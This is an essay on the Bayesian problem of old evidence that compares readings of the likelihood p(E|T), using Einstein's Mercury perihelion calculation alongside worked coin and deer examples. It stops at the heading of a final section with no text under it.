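# Counterfactual readings of p(E|T) and the confirmation of theories by known evidence

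## How a known fact comes to have probability one on every theory

Bayesian confirmation theory, a part of the philosophy of science, uses probability to work out when and how strongly evidence supports a theory. Its main idea is that evidence supports a theory when learning the evidence makes the theory more probable. This idea is hard to apply to facts that people already knew when the theory was proposed, a difficulty philosophers call the problem of old evidence. Many replies to the problem depend on how to read p(E|T), the probability of the evidence E given the theory T.

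The apparatus is small. A credence is a degree of belief, from 0 to 1, that a person holds at a time, and Bayesians require a person's credences to obey the ordinary laws of probability. The quantity p(E|T), known as the likelihood, comes from the ratio formula:

p(E|T) = p(E and T) / p(T), provided that p(T) is above 0.

When someone learns E and nothing else, the new credence in T should equal the old p(T|E). This is updating by conditioning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* breaks it into steps: drop every possibility that conflicts with E to zero, then scale up the remaining ones by a common factor until they sum to 1. Applying the ratio formula in both directions yields Bayes's theorem:

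p(T|E) = p(E|T) × p(T) / p(E).

On the standard account, as *Bayesian Problems of Old Evidence* (Eells 1990) states it, E confirms T for a given person exactly when p(T|E) is greater than p(T). Most of the difficulty with known evidence arises because p stands for the credences of an actual person, which already include everything that person takes for granted.

The account works well in ordinary cases. General relativity, Albert Einstein's theory of gravity, entails that the Sun bends passing starlight, and Arthur Eddington's eclipse expeditions observed this bending in 1919. When T entails E, the likelihood p(E|T) is 1, so Bayes's theorem simplifies to p(T|E) = p(T)/p(E), and the less expected the evidence was, the more it raises the probability of T. A physicist with a credence of 0.1 in the theory and 0.2 in the bending would have raised their credence in the theory to 0.5 after the observation.

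A coin makes a better running example because every number in it can be checked. Suppose a coin has a bias towards heads of either 0.4 or 0.8, so that each toss has that chance of landing heads, independently of the others. Someone with no reason to favour either hypothesis gives each a credence of 0.5. The coin then lands heads twice. The probability of two heads is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 if the bias is 0.4, and 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 if it is 0.8. The ratio of these likelihoods, the Bayes factor, is 4 in favour of the 0.8 bias. Before the tosses, the overall probability of two heads was 0.5 × 0.16 + 0.5 × 0.64 = 0.4, so conditioning on the two heads raises the credence in the 0.8 bias from 0.5 to 0.32/0.4 = 0.8.

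Now let the person already know E, so that p(E) = 1. It follows that p(not-E) = 0. The combination "T and not-E" cannot be more probable than not-E alone, so it has probability 0 as well, and the whole of the credence in T must rest on "T and E". In symbols, p(E and T) = p(T). Put that into the ratio formula, once in each direction:

p(E|T) = p(T) / p(T) = 1

p(T|E) = p(T) / 1 = p(T)

Nothing in the proof depends on what T is about. Every theory with a credence above 0 gets a likelihood of 1, whether it explains E, has no bearing on E or makes E a fluke. (A theory that flatly contradicts E has a credence of 0 by this stage, and the ratio formula assigns it no likelihood at all.)

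A minute after the second toss, the same person knows that the coin landed heads twice. The ratio formula now gives the two heads a likelihood of 1 on both the 0.4 bias and the 0.8 bias, so the Bayes factor has fallen from 4 to 1. Her credence in the 0.8 bias is 0.8, and conditioning on the two heads again does not change it. The two heads are her only reason for thinking that the coin favours heads, but by the definition of confirmation, applied to her current credences, they do not support that opinion at all.

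### Glymour's cases

In the coin example, this looks like a mistake that more careful bookkeeping would fix. The philosopher of science Clark Glymour argued in *Why I Am Not a Bayesian* (1980) that the problem goes deeper, because scientists regularly defend new theories with facts that were common knowledge before the theories existed. Copernicus argued from observations that astronomers had gathered over millennia. Newton argued for universal gravitation from Kepler's second and third laws of planetary motion, which were already established when he published the *Principia*. Glymour's third example, Einstein and the planet Mercury, has become the standard one.

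Mercury's orbit is an ellipse that slowly turns, so its perihelion, the point nearest the Sun, moves forward over time. Seen from Earth, it advances 5,599 arcseconds a century (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). Most of this apparent advance comes from the slow wobble of the Earth's axis. *Empirical Foundations of Relativistic Gravity* reports that the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier attributed about 527 arcseconds of the rest to the pull of the other planets. In 1859 he found that a further 38 arcseconds had no explanation. Simon Newcomb's improved calculation of 1882 raised the unexplained amount to about 43.

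At 43 arcseconds a century, the orbit needs more than 8,000 years to turn through one extra degree. But the measurements were precise enough to make this a serious problem for Newton's theory, and astronomers looked for a solution. Some proposed an unseen planet, Vulcan, inside Mercury's orbit. This was a sensible guess, since Le Verrier had located Neptune by the same kind of reasoning in 1846, but nobody found Vulcan. Others adjusted the law of gravity. *The advance of Mercury's perihelion* (2024) recounts how the astronomer Asaph Hall worked out that the anomaly would disappear if gravity weakened with distance raised to the power 2.00000016 instead of 2. This exponent fits Mercury's orbit, but no one had any other reason to expect it.

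Einstein presented his solution to the Prussian Academy of Sciences on 18 November 1915. He derived an advance of 43 arcseconds a century for Mercury's perihelion, compared it with the astronomers' unexplained 45 ± 5, and reported "complete agreement" (translated in Janssen and Renn 2021, *Einstein and the Perihelion Motion of Mercury*). He wrote to the mathematician David Hilbert the same day that he had obtained the result without any guiding hypotheses, so his calculation relied on neither the hypothetical planet Vulcan nor an altered exponent in Newton's law of gravitation. He later said that the result had given him heart palpitations. Other physicists found the argument enormously forceful, and Glymour conjectures that without it the British would not have mounted the 1919 eclipse expedition.

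But the anomalous advance of Mercury's perihelion was already well known, including to Einstein. *Einstein and the problem of confirmation by previously known evidence* (Weinstein 2022) points to a letter of December 1907 in which Einstein already hoped that a new theory of gravitation would explain it. Let E be the anomalous advance and T general relativity. In November 1915 Einstein's p(E) was 1, or very close to it. Taking it as 1, his p(E|T) was also 1 and his p(T|E) was equal to his p(T), so on the Bayesian definition E did not confirm T. Glymour called this "the absurdity that old evidence cannot confirm new theory".

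In 1913 Einstein and his friend Michele Besso had done the same calculation with an earlier draft of the theory and got 18 arcseconds. They looked for another effect that might supply the missing 25 and found none. Einstein kept working on the draft theory, but Janssen and Renn report that in late November 1915 he listed the figure of 18 among his reasons for having dropped it. The same known fact had counted against the draft and in favour of its successor, general relativity. The ratio formula does not capture this difference. As long as Einstein gave the draft any credence, perhaps because an overlooked effect might still turn up, the likelihood of the anomaly was 1 on both theories.

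Glymour considered some quick solutions and dismissed them as red herrings. One is that nobody is ever quite certain of an observation, so p(E) is always a little below 1. But this allows only a tiny increase in the theory's probability. Since "T and E" cannot be more probable than T, p(T|E) cannot exceed p(T)/p(E). If p(E) is 0.99, a theory that starts at 0.30 can rise to at most about 0.303.

One can try to rescue the reply by measuring confirmation differently. Sprenger (2015), in *A Novel Solution to the Problem of Old Evidence*, discusses David Christensen's proposal to measure it by the difference between p(T|E) and p(T|not-E). In the example just given, if T entails E, the difference is 0.303, because p(T|not-E) is 0. But the measure is undefined when p(E) = 1, where the problem is sharpest, because calculating p(T|not-E) would then require dividing by zero.

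The objection that general relativity does not entail the exact measured value also fails, because the theory can entail that the value lies within a certain interval, which is what astronomers believed in the first place. Another objection is that a perfect Bayesian would have had every possible theory in mind from the start, and so would never meet a new one. Glymour replied that confirmation theory is supposed to explain how good scientists argue by treating them as approximately ideal Bayesians, and good scientists argue from old evidence all the time.

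### Three questions in one expression

If the arithmetic is right and the conclusion is absurd, the natural suspect is the interpretation. "How likely is E, given T?" is a loose piece of English, and someone who already knows E can take it in at least three ways. For the coin that has just landed heads twice, they come out like this:

| What the question asks about E | If the bias is 0.4 | If the bias is 0.8 |
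|---|---|---|
| Taking T as given, how sure am I of E now? | 1 | 1 |
| Taking T as given, how sure would I be of E if I did not know it? | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| How likely would E be if T were true? | 0.16 | 0.64 |

The ratio formula, applied to present credences, correctly gives how sure I am now of the evidence, given the theory. A person who saw two heads and then assumes that the bias is 0.4 should still be certain that she saw two heads, though she should think that something a little unusual happened.

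The other two questions are easy to confuse because they get the same numbers here, but one concerns the state of mind of a person who lacks a piece of information, and the other concerns what a coin of a certain kind tends to do. Suppose a bystander who had bet on two heads cheered loudly. Someone who heard the cheer without seeing the coin would be fairly confident of two heads, even on the assumption that the bias is 0.4. The cheer doesn't change the chance of two heads with such a coin, which is still 0.16.

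Philosophers mostly agree that all three questions make sense, at least for coins. They disagree about which answer to use in Bayes's theorem when judging whether E supports T. Jefferys (2007), in *Bayesians Can Learn from Old Data*, argues that the whole problem is an error of notation. If B is everything relevant that a person knows apart from E, then the probability that equals 1 is p(E|E and B), the probability of E for someone who has already taken E into account. The correct term in the theorem is p(E|B), which leaves E out of the background knowledge and is usually well below 1. On this view, Glymour proved only that nobody may count the same evidence twice.

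Jefferys supports the diagnosis with a reductio, arguing that if observing the anomaly makes its probability 1 on every theory, then Newtonian physics must now predict the anomaly, which is ridiculous. The example is not quite fair, because in his set-up Newtonian physics strictly rules the anomaly out. Once the anomaly is certain, the credence in Newtonian physics falls to 0, and the ratio formula leaves p(E|T) undefined for that theory. The point does hold for the coin, since both biases allow two heads and it is odd to say that a coin with a 0.4 bias was bound to land heads twice.

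The charge of double counting also fits the coin example well. The woman who saw the tosses already used the two heads when she raised her credence from 0.5 to 0.8, so she should not use them again. The charge fits Mercury less well, because Einstein never held a credence in general relativity that left out the anomaly, and so had no earlier update on it to repeat. Jefferys grants that someone has to assign the prior probabilities without taking E into account, and that this "might pose some problems of its own", but does not pursue those problems. Colin Howson has likewise maintained that a straightforward and classically Bayesian solution exists. Glymour, who had anticipated the appeal to counterfactual credences, doubted that anyone could spell it out.

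Replacing only the likelihood in Bayes's theorem can't settle the matter, because the theorem relates quantities that belong to the same set of credences. If we keep the woman's present credences of 0.2 and 0.8 in the two biases and keep p(E) at 1, but change the likelihoods to 0.16 and 0.64, the theorem gives 0.032 for the 0.4 bias and 0.512 for the 0.8 bias. These sum to 0.544, but they should sum to 1 because the coin must have one bias or the other. A counterfactual likelihood therefore has to come with a whole counterfactual set of credences, usually written p*, in which the probability of E and the probabilities of the theories have changed to match.

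### Two problems of old evidence

It also matters which problem a Bayesian is trying to solve. Daniel Garber divided Glymour's puzzle into an "ahistorical" and a "historical" problem, Eells divided it more finely, and Sprenger calls the two sides static and dynamic. The static problem is to explain how a known E can count as evidence for T long after credences have settled. A physicist today, for example, can still cite Mercury's orbit as a good reason to prefer general relativity to Newton's theory. The dynamic problem is to explain how confidence in T rises when someone finds that T accounts for an E already known. Conditioning cannot produce this rise, because it changes credences only in response to something newly learned.

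The coin example raises only the static problem, because both hypotheses were under consideration before the first toss and the two heads changed their probabilities in the usual way when they were observed. Mercury raises both problems. Einstein's confidence in his theory rose in November 1915 although he had learned nothing new about the planet. He had learned that his equations yield 43 arcseconds, and some Bayesians take that discovery to be the real new evidence. A counterfactual likelihood primarily addresses the static problem, since it measures how strongly the anomaly favours one theory over another for a physicist today. Whether it can also explain the rise in Einstein's confidence is a further question.

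## The view that p(E|T) reports present belief

Some Bayesians accept this arithmetic but deny that it leads to an absurdity. They take p(E|T) to be a ratio of a person's present credences, so it should be 1 for anyone who knows E.

Their case starts from what p represents. In the subjectivist position described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003), a single function represents all of an ideally rational person's graded beliefs. Her confidence in T is p(T), and her confidence in E on the supposition that T is a fact is p(E|T). Taking the two numbers from different states of mind can produce nonsense. In the coin example, present credences and counterfactual likelihoods gave probabilities that summed to 0.544.

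Betting gives the ratio formula a firmer basis. Nathan (2008), in *The Theory of Fallible Probability and The Dynamics of Degrees of Belief*, follows an old tradition in treating a credence as the price a person considers fair for a bet that pays 1 if the proposition is true. The credence p(E|T) is then the fair price of a bet on E that goes ahead only if T is true, with a refund otherwise. Call this price x. The buyer gets x back with probability 1 − p(T) and wins 1 with probability p(E and T). A fair price equals the expected return, so

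x = (1 − p(T)) × x + p(E and T),

which rearranges to x = p(E and T) / p(T).

The woman who has seen the coin land heads twice now has a credence of 0.2 that its bias is 0.4. Suppose she insists that two heads still have a probability of 0.16 given that bias, and bets accordingly. For 16 cents she sells a bet that pays $1 if the coin landed heads twice, with a refund if the bias is not 0.4. She also pays 20 cents for a bet that pays $1 if the bias is 0.4, which is a fair price by her own credence. If the bias is 0.4, she loses 84 cents on the first bet and gains 80 cents on the second, a net loss of 4 cents. If the bias is 0.8, she refunds the 16 cents and loses the 20 cents she paid. She could have worked out in advance that she would lose money either way.

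Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book, and many take openness to one as a sign that a person's credences are incoherent. The only safe price for the bet on two heads is $1, as the ratio formula requires. But the argument covers only bets that she makes now, with everything she knows. It proves that 0.16 cannot be her present conditional credence, but it does not prove that present conditional credences are the right measure of how well the two heads support a theory. Someone who uses 0.16 to measure that support need not offer to bet at that price.

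The present-credence view needs a further claim about support itself, that what confirms what depends on what a person already knows. This is plausible. Learning that a fair die shows a multiple of three raises the probability of a six from 1/6 to 1/2. For someone who already knows that the number is even, it raises the probability from 1/3 to 1, and for someone who already knows that the die shows a six, it changes nothing. Old evidence can then look like an extreme case of this dependence, since a person who already knows E gains nothing from hearing it again. Nathan concludes that the theory treats old evidence "precisely as it should".

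### Confirmation as an event

Yet people still cite facts they have known for years as evidence. Eells tried to account for this using only actual credences, partly because he doubted that counterfactual credences have definite values. He treated actual confirmation as an event that occurs when a person for whom p(T|E) is greater than p(T) learns E. For an ideal reasoner, it can happen only once with the same evidence. E is evidence for T, for that person, if the event occurred in the past.

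This describes the coin case sensibly. The two heads confirmed the 0.8 bias when the woman saw them. They no longer confirm it, but they are still part of her evidence for it, because "confirms" describes what E would do to her credences now and "is evidence for" describes what E once did to them.

A drawback is that what counts as evidence then depends on a person's history. Eells gives an example with two facts, E and F. A person starts with p(T) = 0.5, and her credence in T is 0.7 given E alone, 0.9 given F alone and 0.8 given both.

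| Order of learning | Credence in T at each stage | What E did when she learned it |
|---|---|---|
| E, then F | 0.5, 0.7, 0.8 | raised it from 0.5 to 0.7 |
| F, then E | 0.5, 0.9, 0.8 | lowered it from 0.9 to 0.8 |

Two people could start with the same opinions, learn the same facts in different orders and finish with the same credence of 0.8 in T, yet E would be evidence for T for one and against T for the other. Eells accepted that evidence is partly a matter of historical accident in this sense. He said he was neither entirely sympathetic nor entirely unsympathetic to the objection that the order of learning should not matter.

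For those who do object, he offered a test that Brian Skyrms had suggested to him. The test uses an initial set of credences, p₀, and a list of everything the person has since learned. E is part of the evidence for T if p₀ gives T a higher probability on the whole list than on the list with E removed. In the example, T has probability 0.8 on E and F together and 0.9 on F alone, so E counts against T whichever fact the person learned first. F counts in favour of T, because T has probability 0.7 on E alone.

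Eells added that the prior used in this test "need not be actual". This is a large concession, because if p₀ can be a set of credences that nobody ever held, the test no longer reports anyone's present or past belief, and we need another account of where its numbers come from. Even with an actual p₀, the test compares T's probability with and without a fact that the person knows, which is very close to what defenders of counterfactual credences want to do.

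Christensen (1999), in *Measuring Confirmation*, raises a different difficulty. A man wonders whether deer live in a nearby wood. He finds deer droppings, becomes nearly certain that they do, and shortly afterwards finds a shed antler. The antler seems to be just as good a reason for his belief as the droppings, but only the droppings made much difference to his confidence. Suppose his confidence began at 0.5 and each find is 99 times as likely if there are deer as if there are not, independently of the other find. The droppings raise his confidence to 0.99, and the antler then raises it to about 0.9999.

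Skyrms's test treats the two finds equally, but it makes both look weak. If either one is removed, the other still supports a credence of 0.99, so each find makes a difference of less than 0.01, even though together they raised the man's credence from 0.5 to near certainty.

Eells could reply that he was defining when E counts as evidence, not how strong it is, and that the antler did raise the man's confidence a little. Christensen answers that this works only if the man never becomes certain. If people can be certain of facts about the world, as the original puzzle assumes, the droppings could have made him certain of the deer, and then the antler would not have raised his confidence at all. Sprenger adds that the event account cannot reflect later changes in how strong we judge the evidence to be.

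The event account also fails to cover the hardest cases of Glymour's puzzle. For Einstein and Mercury, the event never took place. When a theory was not designed to explain the known fact, as here, Eells took the new evidence to be the discovery of a connection between the two. This may explain why Einstein's confidence rose, but it does not make Mercury's motion itself evidence for the theory, as physicists take it to be.

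### Evidence that is almost certain

The likelihood is forced to be exactly 1 only when p(E) is exactly 1, and there is a respectable case that no observation deserves that much confidence. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey argued that experience is often too vague or ambiguous to justify certainty. He proposed a rule for such cases, now called Jeffrey conditioning. If an experience changes someone's credence in E to q and affects her other opinions only through E, her new credence in T should be

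q × p(T|E) + (1 − q) × p(T|not-E).

In *The problem of old evidence*, van Fraassen (1988) found it remarkable that even Jeffrey had not dismissed Glymour's puzzle by denying that anyone is certain of E. Van Fraassen thought this reply would remove the problem. It removes the strict equality between p(T|E) and p(T), but p(T|E) still can't be much higher than p(T), which is why Glymour dismissed the reply, and p(E|T) has a lower bound.

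The floor takes two steps to derive. "T and not-E" cannot be more probable than not-E, so its probability is at most 1 − p(E). The rest of the credence in T must fall on "T and E", which means that p(E and T) is at least p(T) − (1 − p(E)). Dividing by p(T) gives

p(E|T) ≥ 1 − (1 − p(E)) / p(T).

With p(E) = 0.99, the floor on the likelihood and the resulting range for p(T|E) are as follows.

| p(T) | Lowest possible p(E\|T) | Lowest possible p(T\|E) | Highest possible p(T\|E) |
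|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.495 | 0.505 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.091 | 0.101 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0.0101 |

So p(E|T) can be low even when E is nearly certain, provided that T is improbable. This is little help to someone who wants old evidence to support new theories, because E counts against T when p(E|T) is below p(E), and can make it much less probable. E raises the probability of T most when T entails E, and even then the gain is only about 1 per cent of p(T).

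In the coin example, the support almost disappears even if the woman is not quite certain of the evidence. Suppose she watched from a distance and is only 99 per cent sure of the two heads. Before the tosses, her credence in the 0.8 bias was 0.8 given two heads and 0.3 given any other result. By Jeffrey's rule, her new credence in that bias is 0.99 × 0.8 + 0.01 × 0.3 = 0.795. Her present likelihoods for two heads are about 0.966 on the 0.4 bias and 0.996 on the 0.8 bias. The Bayes factor, which was 4 before the tosses, is now about 1.03.

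Christensen calculates a similar ceiling for comparisons between a theory and its negation. If p(E) is 0.99 and p(T) is 0.75, E can be at most about 1.04 times as probable given T as given not-T. One option, which he credits to Mark Kaplan, is to use the definition only to say whether E supports T, not how much. The definition can still do this because even a tiny increase counts as support. But physicists think Mercury's orbit provides a lot of support for general relativity, and on Kaplan's option a Bayesian can't agree with them.

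### Christensen's measure

Christensen wanted to keep the degrees as well, and to get them from credences that a person has now. His idea was that the usual measure, p(T|E) − p(T), mixes up how closely E is connected to T with how far p(E) still has to rise. The algebra bears him out. Since p(T) is an average of p(T|E) and p(T|not-E), weighted by the probabilities of E and not-E,

p(T|E) − p(T) = p(not-E) × [p(T|E) − p(T|not-E)].

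As E becomes more certain, p(not-E) shrinks towards 0, and so does the whole product. The part in square brackets, which is Christensen's measure, need not change, because Jeffrey conditioning on E leaves p(T|E) and p(T|not-E) as they were, however confident a person becomes, short of certainty. For the 0.8 bias, Christensen's measure is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 both before the tosses and when the woman is 99 per cent sure of the two heads, while the usual measure falls from 0.3 to 0.005.

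The measure is still undefined at p(E) = 1. Christensen replies that nobody should be certain of a fact about the world, and that standard probabilities could not distinguish a fact held with certainty from a logical truth. James Joyce, who defends a version of the same measure, extends it with a theory of probability that allows conditional probabilities on propositions with probability 0. A person can then be certain of E and still have an opinion about how likely T would be if she were wrong about E. The extension makes sense, but p(T|not-E) is then no longer a ratio of her present credences.

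John Earman pointed out that even this extension would not distinguish strong evidence from weak. If T entails E and p(E) = 1, then p(T|E) equals p(T) and p(T|not-E) is 0, so the measure equals p(T) for every such E. For a physicist with a credence of 0.9 in general relativity, every known fact that the theory entails, whether striking or trivial, would support it to degree 0.9.

Christensen found that the trouble arises even without certainty or entailment. In a second version of the deer example, the man has a credence of 0.5 in the deer hypothesis and thinks it very unlikely that he will find droppings or an antler at two particular spots. At first, each possible find supports the hypothesis to a degree of about 0.5. Once he has found the droppings, he is nearly sure of the deer whether or not there is an antler, so the antler's support falls almost to 0. When he finds the antler too,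 the droppings' support falls almost to 0 for the same reason, so the measure assigns almost no support to either piece of evidence, even though both are excellent.

Christensen attributes the problem to a distinction people draw between the specific evidence for a theory and the background they use to interpret it. When they ask how strongly the antler supports the theory, they set aside the droppings but keep the general knowledge that deer shed antlers. A set of credences does not record this distinction. Christensen therefore presented his measure as a useful tool rather than a correct account of confirmation, and he expected any measure that uses only a person's degrees of belief to have the same limitation. The limitation is serious for the present-credence view because it applies even to people who are never quite certain of anything.

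### Van Fraassen's diagnosis

Van Fraassen thought the search for a better formula was a mistake. He distinguished the old tradition of representing opinion by probabilities, which goes back to Pascal and Huygens, from a more recent Bayesian addition, which defines confirmation as an increase in someone's subjective probability. In his view, Glymour's argument threatens only this definition.

Van Fraassen's reason is partly historical. Philosophers of science had used "confirmation" for an objective relation, fixed by the content of the evidence and the theory. Bayesians gave up on such a relation and based their account on personal opinion, but they kept the word. Van Fraassen compared this to defining freedom as the ability to do what is good for you. With such a definition, there are bound to be cases that fit the old concept but not the new one, or the reverse, and old evidence is one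 of them. He therefore argued that the attempt to explain confirmation by subjective probability rests on "a mistaken presupposition". He also called the idea of replacing a person's actual credences with alternative ones hopeless. He accepted that Bayesians must explain why someone's opinion of a theory improves when she realises that it fits a known fact, but he thought this problem concerned our imperfect grasp of what our own theories mean.

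Van Fraassen's position lets a Bayesian keep p(E|T) as a report of present belief by no longer using it to measure support. It is consistent, and it avoids every objection to Eells and Christensen, but it gives up a good deal. Christensen asks us to imagine a perfect reasoner who has never made a logical mistake. Some of her beliefs would still support others, and she would be very confident of some of the supporting beliefs. If she were a physicist, she could report a high credence in general relativity and near certainty about Mercury's orbit. On this view, she could not tell from her probabilities whether her belief about the orbit was a good reason for her belief in the theory.

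## The view that the known fact should be subtracted first

A physicist who is nearly certain of both general relativity and Mercury's orbit can still ask how much more confident in the theory she would become if she did not know about the orbit and then found out. Colin Howson based a reply to Glymour on this question in papers published between 1984 and 1991, and in *Scientific Reasoning*, his textbook with Peter Urbach. In the 1984 wording, which Sprenger quotes, the support that E gives T is the amount by which a person would change his odds on T "were he now to come to know E".

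Someone who already knows E cannot come to know it, so the change has to start from a different state of belief. Let K be a person's background knowledge, everything she takes for granted when she assesses E and T. Howson starts from K−{E}, K with E removed. The counterfactual credences p* are those the person would have if K−{E} were all she knew.

This proposal uses what the person knows now, whereas Eells's depends on whether E raised her confidence at some time in the past. K−{E} includes everything else she knows today, however recently she learned it, and the proposal doesn't require that she ever held the credences p*. Einstein never considered general relativity without knowing about Mercury's anomaly, but he could still ask how plausible the theory was given the rest of what he knew.

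Before Howson took up the idea, Garber proposed in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983) that a known E confirms T if discovering E would have raised our credence in T, had we not already known E. He offered this only as an answer to the static problem, and admitted that there were "some details to be worked out". He left open what exact value below 1 p(E) would have and what would happen to all the other credences. For the rest of the paper, he assumed that some version of the strategy would succeed.

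### Confirmation as a disposition

Garber thought the strategy replaced the usual definition of confirmation with a subtler one. Howson denied that it changed anything. In his view, Bayesian confirmation theory had always been "explicitly a theory of dispositional properties" of a person's beliefs, meaning how those beliefs would change given new information.

There is a good case for this. A sugar cube is soluble even if nobody ever puts it in water, and a credence is similar, since it shows itself in the bets a person would accept. The standard definition of confirmation is also hypothetical. It compares p(T|E) with p(T), and, as Eells points out, p(T|E) can be higher even if nobody ever discovers E. A physicist in 1910 could have judged that a certain eclipse observation would support a theory without expecting anyone to make the observation. If E can confirm T without anyone learning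 E, it seems arbitrary to deny that E confirms T on the grounds that E is already known.

But the two cases differ. Before the eclipse, the physicist's conditional credence is part of her present state of mind, and a bookmaker could discover it by offering her a conditional bet. Once she knows the result, no bet she would now accept reveals p*, because she has to imagine losing a piece of knowledge before she can imagine regaining it. Howson was right that the question has the same form for old and new evidence, but for old evidence the probabilities can't be read off her present credences. Eva and Hartmann (2019), in *On the Origins of Old Evidence*, consider this a serious drawback, because Bayesians usually take probabilities to be a person's actual degrees of belief.

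Howson's other argument concerns what it means to call something evidence. Defenders of the present-credence view reasoned that known facts cannot confirm because confirmation depends on background knowledge. In *Hume's Problem*, Howson (2000) accepted that dependence but argued that to treat E as evidence is to assess it against the rest of what one knows, so E should never have been part of the background. Once we see this, he wrote, "there is no problem". Jefferys makes the same point about notation, but Howson adds that the reduced credences belong to the same person, minus one item of knowledge.

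### The procedure, run on a coin

Howson illustrated his proposal with a coin in 1991, and a coin example supplies the details that Garber left out. For the woman who has seen two heads, E is the two heads and T is the hypothesis that the bias is 0.8. She assesses E's support for T in five steps.

1. **List K.** The coin has a bias of 0.4 or 0.8, the tosses are independent, she has no other reason to favour either bias, and the coin landed heads twice.
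2. **Remove E.** The two heads go, and so does any opinion that rests on them, including her present credence of 0.8 in T.
3. **Assign the counterfactual credences.** With nothing left to favour either bias, p*(T) = 0.5. The hypotheses themselves fix the likelihoods, p*(E|T) = 0.64 and p*(E|not-T) = 0.16.
4. **Apply Bayes's theorem.** With p*(E) = 0.4, the theorem gives p*(T|E) = 0.8.
5. **Read off the support.** E would raise her credence in T from 0.5 to 0.8, and her odds on T from 1 to 4.

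These are the figures from before the tosses, because in this example E is all she has learned since. The second step is the easiest to get wrong. If she removed the two heads but kept the 0.8 she had reached by observing them, conditioning on them again would raise that to about 0.94, which is the double counting that Jefferys warned against.

Putting E back restores K, so p*(T|E) should equal her actual credence in T. Huber (2005), in *Subjective Probabilities as Basis for Scientific Reasoning?*, therefore writes the support as her actual credence in T minus her counterfactual one, p(T) − p*(T), which here is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. This difference is positive exactly when p*(E|T) is greater than p*(E), so E supports T if T would have raised the probability of E.

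Huber also extends the method to evidence that is not quite certain. If someone is not certain of a fact, it is not in K, so she cannot remove it. Instead she supposes that her experience has not yet changed her credence in E. The woman who watched from a distance and is 99 per cent sure of the two heads has a credence of 0.795 in T, compared with 0.5 before the tosses. The support is therefore 0.295, whereas the usual measure gave 0.005. If she were only 60 per cent sure, her credence in T would be 0.6 and the support would be 0.1. Better-established evidence now gives more support, as one would expect.

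The procedure leaves open how to measure the change, and Howson's talk of odds turns out to be useful here. The odds on T are p(T) divided by p(not-T). Howson (2017), in *Putting on the Garber Style?*, written after he had changed his mind about counterfactual credences, gives Bayes's theorem in a convenient form for this:

new odds on T = old odds on T × p*(E|T) / p*(E|not-T).

The last term is the Bayes factor. In Christensen's deer example, removing either the droppings or the antler barely changes the man's credence, but it lowers his odds from 9,801:1 to 99:1, a factor of 99. Measured by the Bayes factor, each find is strong evidence, regardless of which he found first. This works because the finds are independent given the hypothesis and neither one makes him certain.

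### Mercury

Howson ran the same calculation for Mercury. K−{E} is what astronomers knew in about 1916 about the larger bodies in the solar system, the dust clouds and the distances between them, without the measured advance of the perihelion. For the sake of argument he gave general relativity and Newton's theory a prior probability of 1/2 each and treated them as the only candidates. He set the likelihood of the anomaly at about 1 on general relativity and 1/100 on Newton's theory. Then

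p*(E) = 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/100 = 0.505,

and the probability of general relativity rises from 0.5 to about 0.99. Everyone involved knows E, yet its probability in the calculation is only about one half.

The Bayes factor is 100, so a sceptic who began by giving general relativity a probability of 0.01 would end at just over 0.5. The sceptic and an enthusiast would still disagree about whether the theory is true, but they would agree that Mercury's orbit is strong evidence for it. This matches how physicists talk about the case much better than a Bayes factor of 1 does.

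It is less clear where the 1/100 comes from. Each coin hypothesis specifies the chance of heads, but Newton's theory, given the known masses, rules out the 43 unexplained arcseconds. Under that theory, they could occur only if astronomers had missed some matter or made an error, so the 1/100 has to express how likely a well-informed person who had never heard of the anomaly would think that was. Howson presented his numbers as an illustration, and they show that the method can give old evidence a large effect, but not that a physicist who subtracts the anomaly from what she knows will arrive at them.

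### Had I not known E, and had T been true

The counterfactual in Howson's proposal concerns what the believer knows, and leaves the coin or the planet as it is. T then enters in the ordinary way, through the ratio formula applied to the reduced credences:

p*(E|T) = p*(E and T) / p*(T).

For the coin, this gives 0.64, which is also how likely two heads would be if T were true. According to the chance-credence principle, anyone who knows the objective chance of an event, and has no information about how it turned out, should have a credence equal to that chance. If T is true, each toss has a 0.8 chance of heads, so the chance of two heads is 0.64. Without E, the woman has no information about the outcome, so her credence in two heads, given T, should also be 0.64.

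The agreement depends on removing all her information about the outcome. Suppose she also heard the bystander cheer, and knows that he cheers nine times in ten after two heads and one time in ten after anything else. If she removes the two heads from K but keeps the cheer, her credence in two heads becomes about 0.63 given a bias of 0.4 and 0.94 given a bias of 0.8, so the Bayes factor drops from 4 to about 1.5.

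The lower figure correctly measures what seeing the two heads would add for someone who had already heard the cheer. But it is a poor measure of how well each bias accounts for two heads. To get the higher figure, she would have to remove the cheer as well. Knowledge of Mercury's orbit has left far more traces than one cheer, in textbooks and in the astronomers' search for Vulcan, so telling someone to remove E does not by itself specify how much to remove. Glymour, Charles Chihara and Eells all questioned whether the procedure has a definite result. Howson (1991), in *The 'old evidence' problem*, replied that such objections, Chihara's in particular, "are easily dissolved".

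### What the view preserves

If the procedure does work, it solves the static problem with little change to the standard Bayesian assumptions. The credences p* obey the ordinary laws of probability, and the person who holds them can be logically omniscient, an idealisation on which a rational person is certain of every logical truth. Garber had to relax this idealisation to explain the actual rise in Einstein's confidence, a problem he thought the counterfactual strategy did not address. He treated the discovery that general relativity entails the anomaly as new evidence, which requires a person who was previously unsure of a logical truth. Howson rejected that approach. On his proposal, a physicist today can make full use of her knowledge that the theory yields 43 arcseconds when she sets p*(E|T) at 1. Sprenger criticises the proposal on other grounds but sees keeping the standard assumptions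 as one of its main advantages.

On this view, the strength of old evidence can also change. Suppose the woman learns a year later that a hidden magnet would have made the coin land heads on both tosses whatever its bias. On Eells's event account, the two heads are still evidence for the 0.8 bias, because they once raised her confidence in it. On Howson's account, the magnet is now part of K−{E}, so two heads have a probability of 1 on either bias and the support is zero.

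The same evidence can even count against a theory it now supports if the rest of the background knowledge is different. If astronomers had found Vulcan, with enough mass to turn Mercury's orbit by the extra 43 arcseconds a century, Newton's theory would have predicted the observed motion. General relativity would have predicted about 43 arcseconds from Vulcan and another 43 from its own equations, twice the observed excess. With Vulcan in K−{E}, the measurement that Einstein presented in November 1915 would have counted against general relativity.

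## The view that p(E|T) is found by supposing the theory true

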